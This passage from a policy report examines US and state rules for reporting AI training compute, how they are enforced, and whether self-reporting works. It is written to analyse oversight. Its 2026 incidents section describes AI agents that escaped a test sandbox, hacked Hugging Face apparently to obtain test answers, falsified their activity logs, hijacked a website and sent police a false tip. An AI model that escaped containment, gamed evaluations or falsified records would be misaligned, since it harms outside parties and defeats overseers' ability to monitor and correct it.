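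The duty to report depended on what the provider knew. Commerce defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, and a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts. In Commerce's example, an American company that invests in a foreign developer by providing cloud credits must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a covered model. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce what tools they used to detect such training runs, although they normally could not see a customer's code or data.

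The proposal set no size threshold for reportable models. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and suggested they might include the compute used for pre-training. That measure was narrower than the one in the September rule, which also counted fine-tuning. The proposal also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies from its definition of a US provider. A developer might therefore have avoided a report by renting from a subsidiary instead of the American parent, depending on who owned and resold the machines.

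### Audits and penalties for cloud providers

Commerce proposed much stronger enforcement for cloud providers than for developers. It would be able to inspect a provider's written identification programme, assess the provider's compliance every year and request an audit of its procedures. Providers would have to certify that their training reports were true and correct any mistake within 15 days of learning about it. The rule would also ban false statements to the department, made directly or through another person.

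The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. At Clark's 2024 prices, renting H100s for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $69 million, so a provider that hid such a run could have faced a penalty of up to $138 million. A deliberate violation could also have led to a criminal fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

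The penalties differ because the two proposals rest on different laws. The cloud rule used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which carries these penalties. The difference in law does not explain why only the cloud rule provided for audits, since section 705 also allows inspections.

The audits would have tested whether a provider checked its customers' identities, not whether it counted their operations correctly, so a provider that agreed with a foreign developer to understate a training run might have passed. An investigator could still have compared the reported total with the chip-hours on the provider's bills.

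Commerce estimated that the whole proposal would cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because officials did not know how many companies resold cloud services, so their estimates of affected firms ranged from 25 to 1,837. Processing reports from resellers and reports on AI training accounted for about 9 per cent of the cost at either end of the range. Most of the cost came from identifying ordinary customers and keeping the identification programmes up to date.

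### What commenters asked for

Much of the criticism of the cloud rule concerned its wider effects on internet companies. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for companies that run internet infrastructure, wrote that it had "grave concerns" about harm to businesses, users' privacy and American national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accepted the aim of stopping foreign hackers but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed methods would be ineffective. Some commenters had made the same point in 2021, predicting that capable attackers would get around identity checks.

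Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre where Matheny and Buchanan had worked, considered the order's reports on AI training premature, even though the centre was known for its work on computing power. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported customer identification despite its limits, but asked BIS to delay the training reports until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt similar rules. Without such rules, a foreign developer could avoid a report by renting from a provider in another country.

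The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommended that BIS expand the quarterly reports in its reporting rule for developers to give a more accurate picture of companies' red-team results and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware.

Those last two proposals would have addressed false and missing reports. An employee could tell BIS that a company had hidden a training run, and the registry could show that an unknown developer had acquired enough chips for one. Chaudhry came closest among these commenters to asking for technical verification, but his registry corresponds only to the directory in Shavit's plan, which also included weight snapshots and training records.

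### What happened to the two proposals

Comments on the cloud rule closed on 29 April 2024, and comments on the reporting rule closed on 11 October. BIS then had 101 days to finish the reporting rule before Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. BIS does not appear to have published a final version of either rule.

The evidence on whether Commerce finalised the two proposed rules is incomplete. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the reporting rule as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. For the cloud rule, an unofficial index showed no matching final rule as of February 2026 (FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024)). Neither source shows whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposals or left them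 unfinished.

The rescission removed the instruction to collect the reports but left some of the legal authority for it in place. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order, so BIS could still have surveyed AI developers as it surveyed other industries. Trump's 2021 order still provided a basis for requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The requirement to report foreign training runs had rested only on Biden's order.

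### From cloud reports to export licences

On 13 January 2025, a week before the rescission, BIS issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which used the figure of 10^26 operations for export controls. The rule required export licences for advanced chips and for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as described in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

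The rule also returned to part of the concern behind the cloud proposal. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* warned cloud providers that helping companies based outside a list of approved countries to train such models created a substantial risk of illegal exports. A provider could be liable for aiding a violation if the weights were then exported without a required licence. The warning did not require providers to report every foreign training run.

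The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026, it added some customer checks to the licensing terms for certain chips sold to China and Macau. The buyer had to use know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Applicants also had to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. These checks closely resembled the customer-identification half of the 2024 proposal but applied only to companies seeking those licences.

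BIS went further in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009, it had held that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore go to a third country and legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

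The limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is 12 million units of total processing performance. One unit equals a trillion bit operations per second (speed multiplied by bit length). The comparison with the order's cluster threshold works as follows:

1. An H100's speed of 1.6 × 10^16 bit operations per second gives it a rating of 16,000.
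2. Dividing 12 million by 16,000 gives 750 H100s.
3. At 40 per cent of top speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

By the same 16-bit measure, the order's cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s. The 2026 rule also adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between linked sites. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

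To comply, a data centre has to know who its customers are and who ultimately owns them, so the rule includes part of the know-your-customer duty. It does not include the duty to report training. The rule requires a licence whether the customer trains models or runs finished ones, and it sets no threshold for the number of operations in a training run. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

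The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. The new data-centre limit does not apply to customers from most allied countries. A British company could rent 100,000 H100s from an American provider and train a model with 10^27 operations, and the rule would not require anyone to report the run.

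## Self-reporting in operation: what it has and has not revealed

There appears to be no official public account of what companies reported under Biden's order, which companies answered the BIS survey of January 2024, or how officials used the answers. Later rules that kept the same approach, and a series of incidents at AI companies in 2026, provide better evidence of how well self-reporting works.

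### The order's fifteen months

Developers had to report from 28 January 2024 to 20 January 2025, less than a year of the order's fifteen months. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey at a Stanford event, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, it called the survey a "pilot survey". Companies' answers may have led to some of the rule's technical changes, such as leaving out sparsity, but BIS did not say so.

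In the proposed rule, eight months after sending the survey, BIS still put the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15. If BIS had found several such companies through the survey, it should have ruled out zero, unless it chose a wide range to protect confidential answers. It is plausible that there was little to find, since the first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3, came out a month after the rescission. But companies also had to report planned runs, and some were surely planning one that large by late 2024.

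We can't tell from this record whether self-reporting worked. There is no publicly known case of officials learning about a danger from a report, or of a company filing a false one. The absence of known false reports doesn't count in its favour, because BIS had nothing to check the answers against and outsiders never saw them.

### California and New York

Eight months after the rescission, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) adopted the order's threshold in the same wording, covering models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York adopted an identical definition in its RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws also count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the federal rules had not clearly included or excluded.

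| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
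| Public list of large developers | No | Yes |

Before the amendment, New York's penalties would have reached $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million fine is between 1 and 1.5 per cent of Clark's estimate of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For such a company, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and New York's $3 million fine for a later violation is less than 0.6 per cent. The banks' history suggests that the size of these penalties may matter less than whether anyone enforces them.

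Neither law makes developers report their training compute. The 10^26 figure only determines which models the law covers, and developers calculate the compute themselves. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Every three months or so, they send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. California could learn about an unreleased model this way, but it doesn't require developers to report planned training runs, as the order did.

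A developer that undercounts its training operations may avoid SB 53's requirements without filing anything false. An accurate count may also leave a model below the law's threshold. If most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, as McCandlish said, SB 53 required no release report for them, however capable they were. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

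California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. The department must also consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. This is close to the question Shavit asked in 2023, though the law does not suggest a method of verification.

Publication gives outsiders something to check. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the accusation is right, the group could make it by comparing OpenAI's public promises with its public documents. Outsiders could not have done this with the reports under Biden's order, because those were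 confidential.

New York's list of large developers will allow a similar check, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company is missing. They can often estimate a company's revenue, but they will still struggle to prove that its models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Audits in Illinois and evaluations in the EU

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows California's model but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. The Trump administration had strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

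The auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, and makes recommendations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). This means checking whether a company did what it said it would do about catastrophic risks. The auditor isn't specifically required to check the company's count of operations, but could probably do so with access to training logs. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Another law firm, Cooley (2026), describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to third-party verification. No audit has taken place yet.

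The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure (WilmerHale, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*, 2025). If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold and below California's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, which scored about as well, are below both.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can therefore check a company's claims about what a model can do, but testing a finished model gives only a rough idea of its training compute, so the Commission still depends on developers for that figure.

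### Executive Order 14409

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 with a voluntary scheme. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, prompted largely by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks agencies to design a framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
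2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access.

The order contains no compute threshold and says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. Testing a model's abilities avoids the problem of capable models that use little compute, but officials can test a model only once it exists, and only if the developer brings it to them. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, which may make other companies less willing to refuse.

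Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 voluntary evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. No one can document as much for the mandatory reports of 2024. The count comes from the centre itself, and it does not show what the tests found or whether any company changed a model because of them.

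### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

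Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face was also the first to tell the public, on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI could not have reported the incident accurately during those days, which shows that a duty to report depends on the quality of the company's own monitoring.

SB 53 did not make OpenAI report the break-in to California. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

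- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

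The first three clearly did not apply, but the fourth is less clear. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, according to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. California could have argued that this was reportable deception, though it would also have had to show the greater catastrophic risk.

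Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems without permission. The companies may have disclosed some of these cases only because of the publicity around OpenAI, or found them only because they started looking. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

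The main failure in these cases was that the law did not require a report. This is a weakness in the law's definitions, which legislators could fix without new technology. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general has subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it on 16 November. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

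### What compute reports or chips would have caught

Most of the known failures concern what a finished or nearly finished model did. Training compute does not measure that.

| Failure | Would a report on training compute reveal it? | Would chip-based verification? | What revealed it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | No | Hugging Face's own monitoring |
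| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website | No | No | Reuters |
| Claude sends police a false tip | No | No | Anthropic's records of what its models did |
| OpenAI allegedly omits promised risk assessments | No | No | A watchdog comparing public documents |
| A developer understates a run to stay below 10^26 (hypothetical) | No, because the report would be false | Yes, if the methods worked | Training logs, cloud bills or a whistleblower |

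A weight snapshot might have proved that a particular model was running in OpenAI's data centre in July, but it would not have recorded the messages the model sent to Hugging Face. Chip records would be more useful if an agent secretly started its own training run, which did not happen in any of these cases.

Besides their compute, Biden's order required developers to describe their security and any tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws. These reports might have helped a little, since officials might have known beforehand that OpenAI's models were capable of such an attack. But they would not have learned of the attack itself any sooner. Under the quarterly schedule that BIS proposed, OpenAI would have sent its next notification on 15 July and then had 30 days to answer questions. It told the public about the attack within about a week of that date.

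However, these incidents are weak evidence against chip-based verification, because outsiders notice this kind of failure. A hacked company has its own logs and a reason to complain, but a false compute figure has no obvious victim. No state or federal agency checks the figures, so nobody can tell from the public record whether a company has reported a false one. KQED has similarly asked how many other break-ins companies never mentioned. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year from January 2027, but this will cover only reported incidents, so it won't show how many went unreported.

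### Evaluators inside the companies

A third way to check a company's claims is to give investigators access to its staff and records, which requires no special hardware. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from their work. They found, for instance, that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

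According to Mission Local, the terms of the investigation allowed investigators to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded.

More permanent arrangements began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR and three other research organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

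Such evaluators could check far more than a chip could. They can read incident logs, ask engineers why a test went wrong, and compare a model's training logs with the compute figure the company gives. They could have done this in 2023, when no chip could meter a training run. But while the government can compel a bank to admit government examiners, METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and a company with something to hide can choose not to invite evaluators.

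In November 2026, a California state report recommended removing that choice. It proposed that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise wanted California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to get fuller reports of serious incidents. California has already passed laws to recognise independent verification organisations and register AI auditors, but the legislature would still have to require developers to give them access.
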